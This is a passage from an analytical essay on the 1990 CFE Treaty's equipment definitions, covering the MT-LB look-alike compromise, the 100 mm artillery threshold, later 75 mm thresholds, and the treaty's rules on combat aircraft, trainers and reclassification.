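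The Soviet Union insisted during the negotiations that the treaty should not cover the MT-LB at all. It used most of its MT-LBs to tow anti-tank guns. These guns fire directly at their targets, and the treaty did not limit them. But the East European states used the vehicle as a personnel carrier. So did the Soviet army in its northern regions, where the MT-LB moved better over snow and ice than other carriers.

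The treaty's wording weakened the Soviet argument. A fighting vehicle must be designed primarily to carry a squad, but the definition of a personnel carrier omits "primarily". Showing that the MT-LB's main job was towing guns was therefore not enough to exclude it from that category. An MT-LB with ten infantry seats was "designed and equipped" to transport a squad, whatever its unit used it for. The Soviet argument resembled the eastern argument for classifying combat aircraft by mission and was open to the same objection.

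NATO states eventually accepted a Soviet proposal to alter the vehicles that towed guns so that they could no longer carry a squad. In return, the Soviet Union agreed to count all the others. The terms are in a footnote to the list of personnel carriers, which allows states to turn an MT-LB into a look-alike called the MT-LB-AT. To do this, a state had to:

- remove the infantry seats on the left side;
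- weld in ammunition racks, attached to the floor and the side wall at six or more points.

The modified vehicle had to be unable to carry a combat infantry squad. States had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to make these changes, and the footnote set no limit on the number of vehicles. The exception applied only to the MT-LB, so a state could not remove the seats from a BTR-60 and claim the same treatment.

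The table shows how much the outcome depended on what an army had done with the hull.

| Vehicle based on the MT-LB | Equipment or use | Treatment under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MT-LB | Infantry seats and a machine gun | Counted as a personnel carrier |
| MT-LB-AT | Left-hand seats removed, ammunition racks welded in | Reported as a look-alike, not counted |
| R-330P | Radio jamming | Reported as a look-alike, not counted |
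| Tundzha | 120 mm mortar | Counted as artillery |
| Ambulance | Transport of wounded soldiers | Neither counted nor reported |

### What the compromise did to the count

The Soviet Union had 10,200 MT-LBs. When it signed the treaty, it reported that it had not altered 1,300 of them, and only those counted. The other 8,900 were look-alikes, equal in number to about 30 percent of the 29,348 armoured combat vehicles it declared.

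The eastern group had to remove 12,949 armoured combat vehicles to reach its ceiling of 30,000. If all the Soviet MT-LBs had counted, it would have had to remove 21,849, over two-thirds more. If NATO had accepted the original Soviet demand, even the 1,300 would not have counted, and the Soviet Union would not have had to report any MT-LBs. NATO gave up counting most of the MT-LBs but gained information about all of them.

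The State Department acknowledged that the footnote was in effect a method of reduction, and the treaty's article on reductions recognises it as one. A state that destroyed a personnel carrier had to cut it apart, blow it up or otherwise ruin it, but an altered MT-LB could go on towing guns for decades. The ammunition racks were useful for that work, so an army that really needed tractors gave up little by converting its MT-LBs and had a practical reason to leave the racks in place.

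Soviet figures put the number of altered vehicles at 8,900 by 19 November 1990, well before the treaty entered into force. So many were ready that early probably because the work was quick or because many of the vehicles already had racks and fewer seats for use as tractors. Foreign inspectors had no treaty right to watch any alterations. *Soviet Force Reductions*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report, repeated the figure of 8,900 in November 1991 and attributed it to the Soviets' "own account".

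### Could the Soviet Union have put the seats back?

The alteration would not have been hard to reverse. If the ten seats were divided evenly between the two sides, five remained on the right. The footnote required the army to remove seats but not to destroy them, so soldiers with a grinder or a cutting torch could probably have cut through a rack's six welds and refitted the missing seats in an afternoon. With enough workshops, the Soviet Union might have restored thousands of carriers within weeks. Carriers that had been cut in half could not have been restored so quickly.

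Even with seats removed, an altered MT-LB could carry five soldiers, fewer than a normal Soviet squad but more than the two scouts in an M3 Bradley, which the treaty counted as a fighting vehicle. In an emergency, others might have squeezed in around the ammunition. The treaty avoided an argument over how many soldiers make a squad by specifying which seats had to be removed and what had to replace them.

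The State Department defended the arrangement by arguing that the change removed the MT-LB's troop-carrying capacity as effectively as the modifications to many western look-alikes. The comparison reasonably answers the charge that the Soviet Union received special treatment, since an army could also replace the map tables and radios in an M113 command post with benches, but it does not show that any of these changes would last.

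Welding still made the racks harder to remove unnoticed. If they had only been bolted down, a crew could have removed them with hand tools and replaced them before an inspection. Cutting the welds takes longer and tends to leave marks on the metal.

The result was also easy to check once an inspector reached the vehicle, and few of the treaty's distinctions took less technical knowledge to verify. With the rear doors open, the inspector could see whether the left-hand seats were missing and whether the racks were in place and held by at least six welds. The inspector could then compare the interior with the photographs. Inspectors could also use cameras and dictaphones, according to *Inspections and Verification*, another chapter of the Senate committee's report.

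Finding enough of the vehicles was harder. Inspectors had the right to observe the destruction of equipment at official reduction sites, but states could alter these vehicles elsewhere. To find them, inspectors had to rely on visits to declared sites and on challenge inspections in other areas. Each state had to accept only a number of these visits equal to 10 to 20 percent of its inspectable units and facilities, depending on the period. A state could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave reasonable assurance that the area contained no limited equipment.

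A few restored carriers could easily have gone unnoticed, but they would have had little military effect. The Senate committee thought a large violation would involve about 20,000 illegal pieces of equipment, enough for some 25 divisions. All 8,900 altered MT-LBs would have been less than half of that. They would also have needed trained infantry and supporting tanks and artillery, and the committee expected preparations on that scale to give substantial warning. Restoring the carriers would have left the anti-tank units without the space for their gun crews and ammunition.

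The safeguard therefore depended more on continued reporting and inspection than on six welds. Reporting was already incomplete in some countries. The U.S. State Department, for example, listed as an unresolved compliance issue Armenia's apparent failure to declare all its look-alikes based on the MT-LBu, an enlarged MT-LB. From 12 December 2007, Russia provided no treaty data and refused all inspections on its territory, so other governments could no longer use the treaty to check whether the ammunition racks were still in place.

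## Artillery: the 100 mm threshold

The treaty defines artillery by how a weapon fires and by its calibre, the inner diameter of its barrel or launch tube. In the official British print, artillery covers large-calibre weapons that can attack ground targets "by delivering primarily indirect fire". These weapons give essential support to formations that combine tanks, infantry and other arms. Guns, howitzers, pieces that combine the features of both, mortars and multiple launch rocket systems qualify if their calibre is 100 mm or more. The definition also includes certain direct-fire weapons that states might develop in future.

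The calibre test for artillery was simpler than the test for tanks, which also covered weight and gun traverse. Each government had to tell the others the name and calibre of every artillery model it owned, but not the model's range, weight or rate of fire.

### Direct and indirect fire

A crew uses direct fire against a target it can see. The gunner sights the target and points the barrel almost straight at it, and the shell flies fast and flat. Tank guns and anti-tank guns work this way, usually at ranges of up to two or three kilometres.

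With indirect fire, the crew usually cannot see the target. An observer reports its position, and the crew works out the barrel angle and amount of propellant needed to carry a shell over the hills, woods or buildings in between. The observer then reports where the shell landed so the crew can correct its aim. An attacker can use indirect fire to keep defenders under cover while its tanks and infantry advance.

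Guns have long barrels and fire fast shells over long distances. Howitzers fire slower shells in higher arcs, and mortars are short tubes that fire bombs steeply upwards. A multiple launch rocket system is a set of tubes, usually on a truck or tracked vehicle, that can fire dozens of rockets within seconds.

Many weapons can deliver both direct and indirect fire. A howitzer crew can aim directly at an approaching tank, and a tank crew can fire over a hill with an observer's help. Because the treaty defines artillery as delivering "primarily" indirect fire, the howitzer counts as artillery and the tank does not, even if the tank has a 120 mm gun.

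### What the threshold included

The 100 mm threshold was below the calibre of almost all guns and howitzers in service. Defence iQ's *Artillery Sector Report* puts the world's stock at more than 122,000 pieces at the end of the 1980s. Towed pieces made up 78 percent of these and were mostly 105 to 155 mm in calibre, while self-propelled pieces were mostly 122 to 203 mm.

A slightly higher threshold would have favoured NATO. Of the 40 western guns and howitzers on the 1990 list, 15 have a calibre of 105 mm, including the British Light Gun, which a helicopter can carry. The eastern half of the list has only one 105 mm model, a Schneider gun from 1936. NATO was only just over its artillery ceiling, so a threshold of 110 mm would probably have brought it under.

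Every rocket launcher that either side had listed was above the threshold. The smallest was the German LARS at 110 mm, and the most common Soviet launcher, the BM-21, fires 122 mm rockets. FAS's online copy of the list has the wrong calibre for several launchers. For example, it lists the Soviet Smerch as 280 mm and the BM-24 as 220 mm, while the British print has 300 and 240 mm. The British print wrongly lists the Soviet Uragan, which fires 220 mm rockets, as 280 mm. These errors don't affect which launchers counted, because every figure is well above 100 mm.

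Mortars were different because the threshold fell between common sizes. Mortars of 107 and 120 mm counted, while the 81 mm mortars of western infantry and the 82 mm mortars of eastern infantry did not. A heavy mortar counted whether it was used on the ground or mounted in a vehicle. The list explicitly covers both uses for several models, such as a 120 mm Soltam/Tampella mortar that armies also mounted on the M113. An M113 with an 81 mm mortar was classified only as a look-alike.

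Negotiators had practical reasons to leave out the smaller mortars. Infantry battalions on both sides had them, so including them would have added thousands of weapons to the count. They would also have been hard for inspectors to find. An 81 mm mortar weighs about 40 kg and comes apart into loads that soldiers can carry, while a 120 mm mortar weighs around 200 kg and normally needs a vehicle. According to the White House's analysis for the Senate, inspectors had restricted access to buildings with doors less than two metres wide. A state could have hidden 81 mm mortars in such buildings.

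### Calibre as a measure of firepower

Calibre is a reasonable guide to the destructive power of a single shell. The weight of similarly shaped shells increases roughly with the cube of their calibre, so a 155 mm shell weighs about three times as much as a 105 mm one. Calibre is a much poorer guide to range, and it does not reflect how many shells or rockets a weapon can fire. The table gives approximate handbook figures for standard ammunition.

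| Weapon | Calibre | Weight of each shell, bomb or warhead | Range | Counted as artillery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L16 mortar | 81 mm | 4 kg | 6 km | No |
| D-48 anti-tank gun | 85 mm | 10 kg | 19 km | No |
| Light Gun | 105 mm | 15 kg | 17 km | Yes |
| 2B11 mortar | 120 mm | 16 kg | 7 km | Yes |
| BM-21 rocket launcher | 122 mm | 18 kg (40 rockets) | 20 km | Yes |
| M109 howitzer | 155 mm | 43 kg | 18 km | Yes |
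| M240 mortar | 240 mm | 130 kg | 10 km | Yes |

The 85 mm D-48, a Soviet anti-tank gun from the 1950s, could fire further than the Light Gun and almost three times as far as the 120 mm mortar. The treaty did not count it because its calibre was below 100 mm, and its main job was direct fire in any case.

The largest distortion involves rocket launchers, because the treaty counted a launcher and a gun as one piece each. A BM-21 can fire its 40 rockets in about 20 seconds, delivering some 700 kg of warheads. A Light Gun fires two or three shells in that time, or less than 50 kg. The gap narrows in a long battle, because the gun can keep firing while the launcher's crew spends around ten minutes reloading. But the treaty was meant to prevent surprise attacks, and in the opening minutes of one the launcher is far more powerful. A state at its ceiling could therefore have increased its firepower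 considerably by replacing old 105 mm guns with rocket launchers.

Calibre is easy to check from outside, and a gun's owner cannot change it without fitting a new barrel. Negotiators could instead have weighted each weapon by range, shell weight and rate of fire, but governments would have had to exchange and check much more data. Range and shell weight also depend on the ammunition, which an army can change without touching the weapon.

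A precise threshold also encourages countries to design weapons just below it. Poland later developed a 98 mm mortar, the M-98, apparently so that it would not count toward the treaty's limits. If a weapon's purpose takes precedence over its parameters, as the State Department argued for tanks, other governments could have challenged such a mortar. Their case would have been weaker than for a tank, though, because the general description of artillery also requires a "large calibre", and the only figure the treaty gives for that is 100 mm.

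### The Soviet anti-tank gun

A 100 mm Soviet anti-tank gun met the calibre threshold exactly but did not count as artillery. The State Department told the Senate that the artillery definition reflected a compromise to exclude this gun, which could fire indirectly but was "relatively inaccurate in that fire mode". The online text of the department's analysis calls it the T-10.

"T-10" is almost certainly a mistake for "T-12". The Soviet T-10 was a heavy tank with a 122 mm gun, while the T-12 was a towed 100 mm anti-tank gun that entered service in 1961. Neither the T-12 nor its improved version, the MT-12, appears in the British print of the list. The online analysis has similar errors, such as "Article 11" for Article II, so the wrong digit may have come from scanning.

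The T-12 was a poor substitute for a howitzer, probably because of its design. Its barrel rises only about 20 degrees, so it cannot drop shells steeply behind a hill. The shell and propellant come in a single case, so the crew cannot vary the charge to suit the distance, as howitzer crews do. The MT-12's maximum indirect range is about 8 km, roughly half that of the Soviet D-30 howitzer.

The gun was mainly meant for direct fire, so it arguably failed the general definition anyway. But its purpose alone would not have excluded it, because the list includes the BS-3, a 100 mm Soviet gun from the Second World War that armies had also used against tanks. The BS-3 can raise its barrel to 45 degrees and fire about 20 km. The two guns therefore differed in how well they performed in indirect fire.

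The MT-12's usual tractor was the MT-LB, so if a Soviet anti-tank unit had altered MT-LBs, neither its guns nor its tractors counted toward the treaty's limits. If the guns had counted, each one would have added to the artillery that the eastern group had to remove.

Like the exemption for carriers with anti-tank missiles, this result suits a treaty against large offensives. But inaccuracy is hard to test in other weapons. The treaty sets no standard of accuracy, and an inspector cannot tell how accurate a parked gun is by looking at it. Better ammunition or sights might also make an inaccurate gun accurate enough.

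### Future direct-fire guns

The last sentence of the definition addresses that risk by applying the artillery ceilings to any future large-calibre direct-fire system with "a secondary effective indirect fire capability". According to the State Department, negotiators had in mind anti-tank or anti-aircraft guns that could match artillery in indirect fire. Without the clause, a government could have built a gun that worked as a howitzer, called it an anti-tank gun and deployed it without limit.

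The State Department said that no such guns existed in 1990, but at least one existing gun seems to have come close. Romania's 100 mm M1977 anti-tank gun, in service since 1975, can raise its barrel to 37 degrees and fire high-explosive shells about 20 km, as far as the listed BS-3, but it is not on the 1990 list. The negotiators may have thought it inaccurate, like the T-12, or classified it by its name and main role. The clause on future systems did not apply to the M1977 because it already existed.

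The wording also leaves "effective" undefined, so a government could argue that its new gun was too inaccurate to count. The Soviet Sprut-B, a 125 mm anti-tank gun from the late 1980s, is a hard case. It can fire high-explosive shells about 12 km, further than the MT-12 but not as far as most howitzers, and its barrel rises only 25 degrees.

It is also unclear when an improved gun becomes a "future" one. If Soviet engineers had put the T-12's barrel on a new carriage that allowed steep fire, Moscow could have called it a version of an exempt gun, while other governments could have called it a new system. The type rule would not have settled the dispute, because it applies only to models on the list. The dispute would have gone to the Joint Consultative Group, where Moscow could have blocked a decision.

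Taken literally, the clause could cover a future tank whose gun was effective in indirect fire, and that tank would count against two ceilings. The State Department's examples suggest that nobody intended this.

### The 75 mm thresholds

Two later agreements borrowed the treaty's categories but lowered the artillery threshold to 75 mm. The first was the Dayton peace agreement of 1995, which ended the Bosnian War. Its *Annex 1B*, published by OHR, the international office that oversees the peace, required the parties to exchange data in the CFE categories with the lower artillery threshold. Bosnia and Herzegovina, its two constituent entities, Croatia and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia used the same threshold in the arms limitation agreement they signed in Florence in June 1996.

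Djokic (2025), in *Subregional Arms Control and Conflict Prevention in the Western Balkans*, attributes the change to regional circumstances and the capabilities of the armed forces. This probably reflects the lighter weapons in local use. Yugoslavia had produced its own 76 mm mountain gun, and 82 mm mortars were common on all sides. In a mountainous country with few good roads, these light weapons did much of what heavier artillery would have done in Germany. A 75 mm threshold included both but left out the 60 mm mortars that small infantry units carry.

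The ceilings fit this explanation. The CFE Treaty allowed each group equal numbers of tanks and artillery pieces, but the Florence Agreement allowed Yugoslavia 3,750 artillery pieces and only 1,025 tanks. The lower threshold brought many more artillery pieces into the count, so the parties set a higher ceiling for them.

The agreement also shows that a limit at 75 mm can work, at least for small armed forces. The parties finished their required reductions by November 1997, and Djokic reports that their holdings have stayed well below the ceilings. They planned only 13 inspections for 2024. Tracking every 82 mm mortar between the Atlantic and the Urals would have been far harder.

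The UN Register of Conventional Arms, created in 1991, is a voluntary system through which governments report their arms imports and exports each year. It does not limit weapons, so lowering a threshold means governments have more to report but does not require them to scrap anything. The Register's original threshold for artillery was 100 mm. Expert groups discussed changes to its categories in 1994, 1997 and 2000 without reaching agreement, and a fourth group recommended lowering the artillery threshold to 75 mm in 2003.

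The group's report, United Nations (2003), notes that a lower calibre threshold would cover 81 and 82 mm mortars, which fighters had used widely in recent conflicts, particularly in Africa. The group also wanted more governments to take part, and Africa had the lowest participation of any region, with only 6 percent of its states reporting for 1998 and 32 percent for 2001. The Register covered heavy weapons, so countries that fought mainly with light ones had little to report. At a UN workshop in Ghana, West African officials had suggested that a lower artillery calibre could make the Register more relevant to them.

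The new definition kept the phrase "primarily indirect fire" but had no clause on future direct-fire guns. The experts also considered a 35 mm threshold, which raised the question of where artillery ends and light weapons begin.

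## Combat aircraft: which trainers were exempt and which had to be disarmed

The treaty defines combat aircraft without a numerical threshold, unlike tanks and artillery, so an aircraft of any size, speed or bomb load could count. The two alliances argued instead over whether to count aircraft by capability or by mission.

### Capability or mission

NATO at first wanted to leave aircraft out of the talks. It changed its position in May 1989, after an initiative by President George H. W. Bush, and on 13 July it proposed a definition of combat aircraft and a ceiling of 5,700 for each side. Hansard's *Combat Aircraft* records the wording that the Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave later gave Parliament. The definition covered permanently land-based aircraft "of a type initially constructed or later converted to drop bombs", launch missiles, fire guns or use any other weapon, as well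 as versions modified for another military job.

NATO's test classified aircraft by type rather than individually. Soviet designers had built the MiG-21 to fire missiles and guns, so every land-based MiG-21 would have counted, including those that carried cameras or belonged to training regiments.

The eastern states wanted to leave out interceptors and trainers, and their best argument was that the treaty aimed to prevent large offensives. Interceptors shoot down aircraft that enter their own country's airspace, and some Soviet interceptors could do little else. The Tu-128, for example, patrolled the far north with four air-to-air missiles and no bombs. If such aircraft came under the same ceiling as bombers, the Soviet Union would have to give up air defence to keep its attack aircraft, or the reverse. The Soviet deputy foreign minister Viktor Karpov called it "totally unjustified" to include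 "a purely defensive weapon", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alliances in Turmoil* reported in November 1989.

NATO replied that many of the same aircraft could also attack ground targets. General John Galvin, the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, objected in particular to leaving out the MiG-25, the MiG-29 and the Su-27. Air & Space Forces Magazine compared the MiG-25 and MiG-29 with the American F-16, which could both fight other aircraft and bomb ground targets.

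The comparison fits the MiG-29 better than the MiG-25. The interceptor version of the MiG-25 carried only air-to-air missiles, but a reconnaissance version could also drop bombs. Exempting MiG-25 interceptors would therefore have required inspectors to tell the two versions apart at every airfield. NATO's case was weakest for the Tu-128, though even a pure interceptor can help an offensive by protecting the attacker's bases and freeing other fighters to escort bombers.

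The two sides then tried separate ceilings. In February 1990 NATO lowered its main ceiling to 4,700 and offered an extra 500 for interceptors, according to Hansard's *NATO Arms Definitions*. NATO also agreed to exclude aircraft whose primary function was training. The Soviet Union wanted separate allowances for 1,500 interceptors and 1,500 combat-capable trainers. In July it lowered the trainer figure to 750.

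| Position | Main ceiling | Interceptors | Combat-capable trainers | Total for each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO, February 1990 | 4,700 | 500 | No separate ceiling | 5,200 |
| Soviet Union, before July 1990 | 4,700 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7,700 |
| Soviet Union, July 1990 | 4,700 | 1,500 | 750 | 6,950 |
| Treaty, November 1990 | 6,800 | Included | Included | 6,800 |

The totals are only roughly comparable, because the proposals differed on which bombers and naval aircraft the main ceiling covered.

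Separate ceilings would have been difficult to enforce. An inspector could count the MiG-29s at an airfield but could not tell which were interceptors, and a commander could change their roles between visits. In October the Soviet Union dropped its demand for separate ceilings, which largely gave NATO the definition it wanted. NATO in turn raised the overall ceiling to 6,800, only 150 below the combined total the Soviet Union had asked for in July.

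### The final definition

The treaty defines a combat aircraft as a fixed-wing or swing-wing aircraft "armed and equipped to engage targets" with guided missiles, unguided rockets, bombs, guns, cannons or "other weapons of destruction". The definition also covers any version of such an aircraft that performs another military function, such as reconnaissance or electronic warfare (for example, jamming enemy radars and radios). It excludes primary trainers.

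Most of the treaty's definition of combat aircraft follows NATO's proposal. It covers interceptors, as well as versions of combat aircraft that carry cameras or jammers instead of weapons. The eastern states gained more from other parts of the treaty, which gave them the higher ceiling, a separate arrangement for land-based naval aircraft and a right to disarm some of their trainers.

The phrase "other weapons of destruction" was a precaution against new technology. In the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate, the State Department said the parties understood the phrase to cover weapons that do not fire projectiles. An aircraft whose only weapon was a powerful laser would therefore count as a combat aircraft.

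NATO's draft definition covered aircraft types designed to use weapons, while the final treaty's definition covers aircraft "armed and equipped" to use them. On its own, the final wording might have let a government take the missile rails off a fighter and claim that it no longer met the definition. The type rule prevents this for the 55 combat aircraft types on the list of existing types, which count regardless of what they are carrying.

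The definition has no performance threshold, so aircraft with very different capabilities counted equally toward the ceiling. The list that FAS reproduces includes both the MiG-15, which fought in the Korean War, and the MiG-31, an interceptor that entered service about 30 years later. An air force at its limit could therefore become much stronger by replacing old aircraft with new ones.

A numerical threshold would have been hard to write. The obvious measure, bomb load, varies with how far an aircraft has to fly and how much fuel it needs. A threshold low enough to include interceptors, many of which carry only a few light missiles, would also have included many trainers. For each combat aircraft, governments had to give each other only the type and its national name, not performance figures.

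The list omits some aircraft that the definition seems to cover. The Soviet Blackjack, a long-range nuclear bomber, is plainly armed and equipped to engage targets, but the Soviet Union did not declare it because it was a strategic weapon. The two superpowers were negotiating limits on such bombers in separate talks on strategic nuclear arms. The treaty has no written exemption for them, however, and the list includes the Mirage IV, which France had built as a strategic nuclear bomber. The parties therefore accepted an exclusion by mission after all, but only for the superpowers' aircraft.

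A dispute over old aircraft concerned the words "armed and equipped" more directly. American intelligence agencies believed that the Soviet Union had about 1,000 combat aircraft in the treaty area in November 1990 that it had not declared. Many were in storage at airfields, and the Soviet Union had not tried to hide them. It argued that they were old and did not meet the treaty's definition. After the United States raised the matter in the Joint Consultative Group, the Soviet Union added between 100 and 200 aircraft to its declaration. The American negotiator James Woolsey told senators in 1991 that about 800 remained undeclared, though the Soviet Union had since destroyed many of them.

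The Soviet position was reasonable for an airframe without engines or weapons, because it could not engage targets. But most such aircraft presumably belonged to listed types, and the type rule makes no exception for aircraft in poor condition. Counting another 800 aircraft would have increased the eastern group's required reductions by half.

### Primary trainers

Air forces usually train fighter pilots in stages. A student learns to fly in a simple aircraft, moves to a faster jet trainer to practise formation flying and basic weapon delivery, and then learns to fly a particular fighter in its two-seat version. The treaty treated the aircraft used in the last stage differently from those used in the earlier ones.

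The CFE Treaty exempts primary trainers without defining the term. The White House acknowledges this in its analysis and points to a heading in the list of existing types as a working definition. The heading describes aircraft that are "designed and constructed for primary flying training" and that may have "only limited armament capability necessary for basic training in weapon delivery techniques".

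The definition of a primary trainer has two tests, one for the original purpose of the design and one for its weapons, and neither sets a numerical limit. A trainer with a gun and practice bombs could clearly pass, but the definition does not specify how many bombs, what size of gun or what sort of missile would be too much. States had to report the type of any armament on their primary trainers, which they did not have to do for combat aircraft. Other governments could therefore see what a trainer carried but had no agreed limit to compare it with.

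The exemption also depended on what the word "primary" described. According to Waldegrave's summary, NATO proposed excluding aircraft whose *primary function* was training. Read literally, that would have exempted the two-seat MiG-21, which air forces used mainly to train pilots for the ordinary MiG-21. The treaty exempts only aircraft designed for *primary training*, which leaves out the two-seat MiG-21 because its designers adapted it from a fighter.

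### Close pairs of trainers

With such a loose test, negotiators settled the matter by naming models. The lists separate several aircraft that were close relatives.

| Counted as a combat aircraft | Exempt as a primary trainer | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Jet A | Alpha Jet E | Two versions of one Franco-German design |
| MB-339 | MB-326 | An Italian trainer and its predecessor |
| F-5 | T-38 | An American fighter and trainer from one family |

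The clearest case is the Alpha Jet, which France and Germany developed together. Each country bought about 175. France wanted a trainer, so its version is the E, for *école* (school). Germany wanted a light attack aircraft to support ground troops, so its version is the A, for *appui* (support). Both versions have two seats and two engines and can carry a gun pod and weapons under the wings. The German version has better equipment for navigation and aiming weapons.

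France had ordered the Alpha Jet as a trainer with some ability to practise weapon delivery, and Germany had ordered it as an attack aircraft, so it was fairly reasonable to count only the German version as a combat aircraft. Negotiators did this by listing the "Alpha Jet A" as a type of its own, much as they had separated Norway's NM-116 from the M-24. If they had listed the "Alpha Jet", all the French trainers would have counted as well.

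The treaty's entry for the Alpha Jet A continued to apply when the aircraft's role changed. Germany gave 50 of its Alpha Jets to Portugal in 1993, and the Portuguese air force used some of them for training. Those aircraft still counted under the treaty as versions of the Alpha Jet A, although they could have become exempt under the eastern states' definition, which was based on mission.

The different treatment of two Italian trainers is harder to justify. The MB-339 is on the list of combat aircraft and the MB-326 is exempt, although Aermacchi developed the MB-339 from the MB-326 and the Italian air force used both mainly to train pilots. Armed versions of each could also carry a little under two tonnes of weapons. A possible reason for the difference is that Italy planned to use its MB-339s for light attack in wartime, while most of its MB-326s were unarmed.

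Italy's aerobatic display team, the Frecce Tricolori, flies a version of the MB-339 with smoke generators for coloured trails. Read literally, the type rule classed even these display aircraft as combat aircraft. Britain's Red Arrows fly the Hawk, which was exempt because it is on the list of primary trainers.

The Hawk had more obvious military uses than a display aircraft. In the 1980s Britain modified nearly 90 of its Hawks to carry two Sidewinder air-to-air missiles as well as a gun. In a war, instructors would have flown them alongside Tornado fighters to defend British airfields. This planned combat mission went well beyond what a student needs for "basic training in weapon delivery techniques".

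The exemption for the Hawk is hard to reconcile with NATO's position on interceptors. NATO had refused to exempt Soviet interceptors, arguing that their defensive mission could change, but it obtained an exemption for a trainer that also had a defensive combat mission. NATO could reply that the Hawk was designed as a trainer and that a small, subsonic aircraft with two short-range missiles was no substitute for a MiG-29. This is a fair military point, but it depends on a judgement about how much capability is too much, and the definition is not based on that kind of judgement.

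The L-39, a Czechoslovak jet, was the eastern equivalent and the standard trainer of most Warsaw Pact air forces. It is on both halves of the list because Germany had inherited some from East Germany. The list does not distinguish between the basic version and the more heavily armed L-39ZA. The basic version has two attachment points for weapons under its wings. The L-39ZA has four, along with a 23 mm cannon under the fuselage, and can carry over a tonne of bombs and rockets.

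The eastern states probably gained more than NATO from the exemption for primary trainers. NATO was 861 combat aircraft below its ceiling, so it could have counted several hundred trainers without scrapping any aircraft. The eastern group was already over its ceiling. The Soviet Union alone had received about 2,000 L-39 trainers, and if half of these were in the treaty area, counting them would have raised the group's required reductions by nearly two-thirds.

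Some entries do not fit the heading. The PD-808 on the western list was an Italian business jet that was not designed for primary flying training, and the Italian air force used it for transport and electronic warfare. It was unarmed, so it would not have counted as a combat aircraft even without the entry. The list may have been a convenient place to put it.

A trainer's exemption did not necessarily cover every later version, because the type rule appears under the list of combat aircraft but not under the list of primary trainers. This left open the status of aircraft such as the Hawk 200, a single-seat, radar-equipped fighter that British Aerospace had developed from the Hawk trainer. With no seat for an instructor, it would have been hard to classify as a trainer. Britain sold it only to countries outside the treaty area, so the parties never had to decide whether it was exempt.

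### The seven models that states could disarm

Two-seat versions of combat aircraft, which the treaty calls combat-capable trainers, counted in full because they were versions of listed types. This was a problem for the Soviet Union, which had hundreds of them, many of which lacked a radar and most of the weapons of the single-seat version. The treaty let states remove some of these trainers from the count by certifying that they were unarmed, rather than setting a separate ceiling for them.

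The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* (1990) names seven eligible models:

- the Su-15U, MiG-23U and MiG-25U, trainers for pilots of supersonic fighters and interceptors;
- the Su-17U, for pilots of a swing-wing attack aircraft;
- the MiG-15U and MiG-21U, for pilots of older fighters;
- the UIL-28, for pilots of the Il-28, a jet bomber from the late 1940s.

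The "U" stands for the Russian word for training. The treaty does not define a combat-capable trainer, and the State Department explained that negotiators worked from a general understanding. A two-cockpit version of an aircraft could be a candidate if the ordinary version had one cockpit. The Il-28 bomber fits this description because its standard version has a single pilot's cockpit, although it carries a crew of three.

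The list of seven, unlike the lists of existing types, is "final and not subject to revision", so a state could not build a new two-seat fighter, call it a trainer and ask for the same treatment. The list also excluded two-seat versions of the newest Soviet aircraft, the MiG-29 and the Su-27. The MiG-29 trainer has no radar, so on capability alone the case for including it was about as strong as for some of the older models.

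The names on the list are inexact. The Soviet air force called its two-seat MiG-23 the MiG-23UB, and it had two trainer versions of the MiG-25, the PU and the RU. The parties must have meant the seven names to cover small families of aircraft. Poland and other eastern states also had several two-seat Su-22s, which were export versions of the Su-17. It is less clear whether "Su-17U" covered them. The list of combat aircraft has separate entries for the Su-17 and the Su-22, which suggests that it did not.

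### Limits on numbers and time

Each state could remove no more than 550 aircraft from its count in this way, of which no more than 130 could be MiG-25Us. The caps covered all reclassified aircraft, whether or not they had needed disarming. The protocol gives no reason for the lower MiG-25U cap. The MiG-25 was one of the world's fastest military aircraft and was still in front-line service, so other governments may have worried more about the trainers' reclassification being reversed.

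The Soviet Union's declaration, as revised in February 1991, amounts to 6,611 combat aircraft, with 5,582 on its own territory in the treaty area and 1,029 in Eastern Europe. The single-country limit was 5,150, so it had to remove 1,461. It could meet more than a third of that obligation by reclassifying 550 trainers.

Reclassification was also the least drastic way to reduce combat aircraft, because a reclassified trainer stayed in the air force and kept flying with pilots. A state could otherwise destroy aircraft or, within limits, put them on display, use them on the ground to train mechanics or turn them into target drones.

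States had until November 1995, the same 40 months as for other reductions, to disarm and certify these aircraft. An aircraft counted until the state had completed its certification, even if its weapons had already been removed. A trainer that missed the deadline continued to count for as long as the state kept it in the area.

### Disarming and certification

If a trainer contained any of the components listed in the protocol, the state had to disarm it by removing them all before certifying it. If the trainer contained none, the state only had to certify it.

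The State Department said the aircraft in the second group "have never been armed". The protocol's wording is broader because it covers any aircraft that currently has none of the components. If the Soviet air force had stripped them from a MiG-21U years earlier to save weight, the aircraft would qualify for certification without disarming under the protocol but not under the American description. The difference had little effect on the aircraft's final condition because both routes ended with the same certification. Before first certifying an aircraft that had needed no disarming, a state also had to show other governments what an armed aircraft of the same type looked like.

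Disarming had to leave the aircraft unable to use any weapon and unable to operate systems for electronic warfare or reconnaissance. The state had to remove four groups of components:

- fittings made specifically for weapons, such as special hardpoints (reinforced attachment points under the wings or fuselage), launchers and weapon mounts;
- the units and panels with which a pilot selects, arms and fires or launches weapons;
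- aiming and weapon guidance equipment, unless it was an integral part of the navigation or flight control system;
- the units and panels of electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems, along with their antennas.

The procedure for disarming trainers covers the last group because the treaty counts reconnaissance and electronic warfare versions as combat aircraft even if they carry no weapons. If the procedure had left this group out, a state could have taken the missiles off a MiG-25U, fitted cameras or jammers, and kept a useful military aircraft outside the limits.

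Hardpoints needed their own rules because many also carry fuel tanks. The state could keep a general-purpose hardpoint but had to disable any part that worked only with weapons or the other prohibited systems. If a special hardpoint was built into the wing or fuselage and removing it would damage the aircraft, the state could leave it in place but had to make it unusable.

States also had to remove the wiring. If removing all of it was not technically practicable, they could cut out sections in places they could reach. They could use any technical method.

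A MiG-21U might have a gunsight and two hardpoints that can carry either missiles or fuel tanks. To disarm it, mechanics would remove the missile launchers, the gunsight and the switches that select and fire the weapons. They would disable the parts of the hardpoints that serve only missiles, then pull out or cut the weapon circuits. The aircraft could still fly as fast and carry extra fuel, but its pilot could no longer aim or release a weapon.

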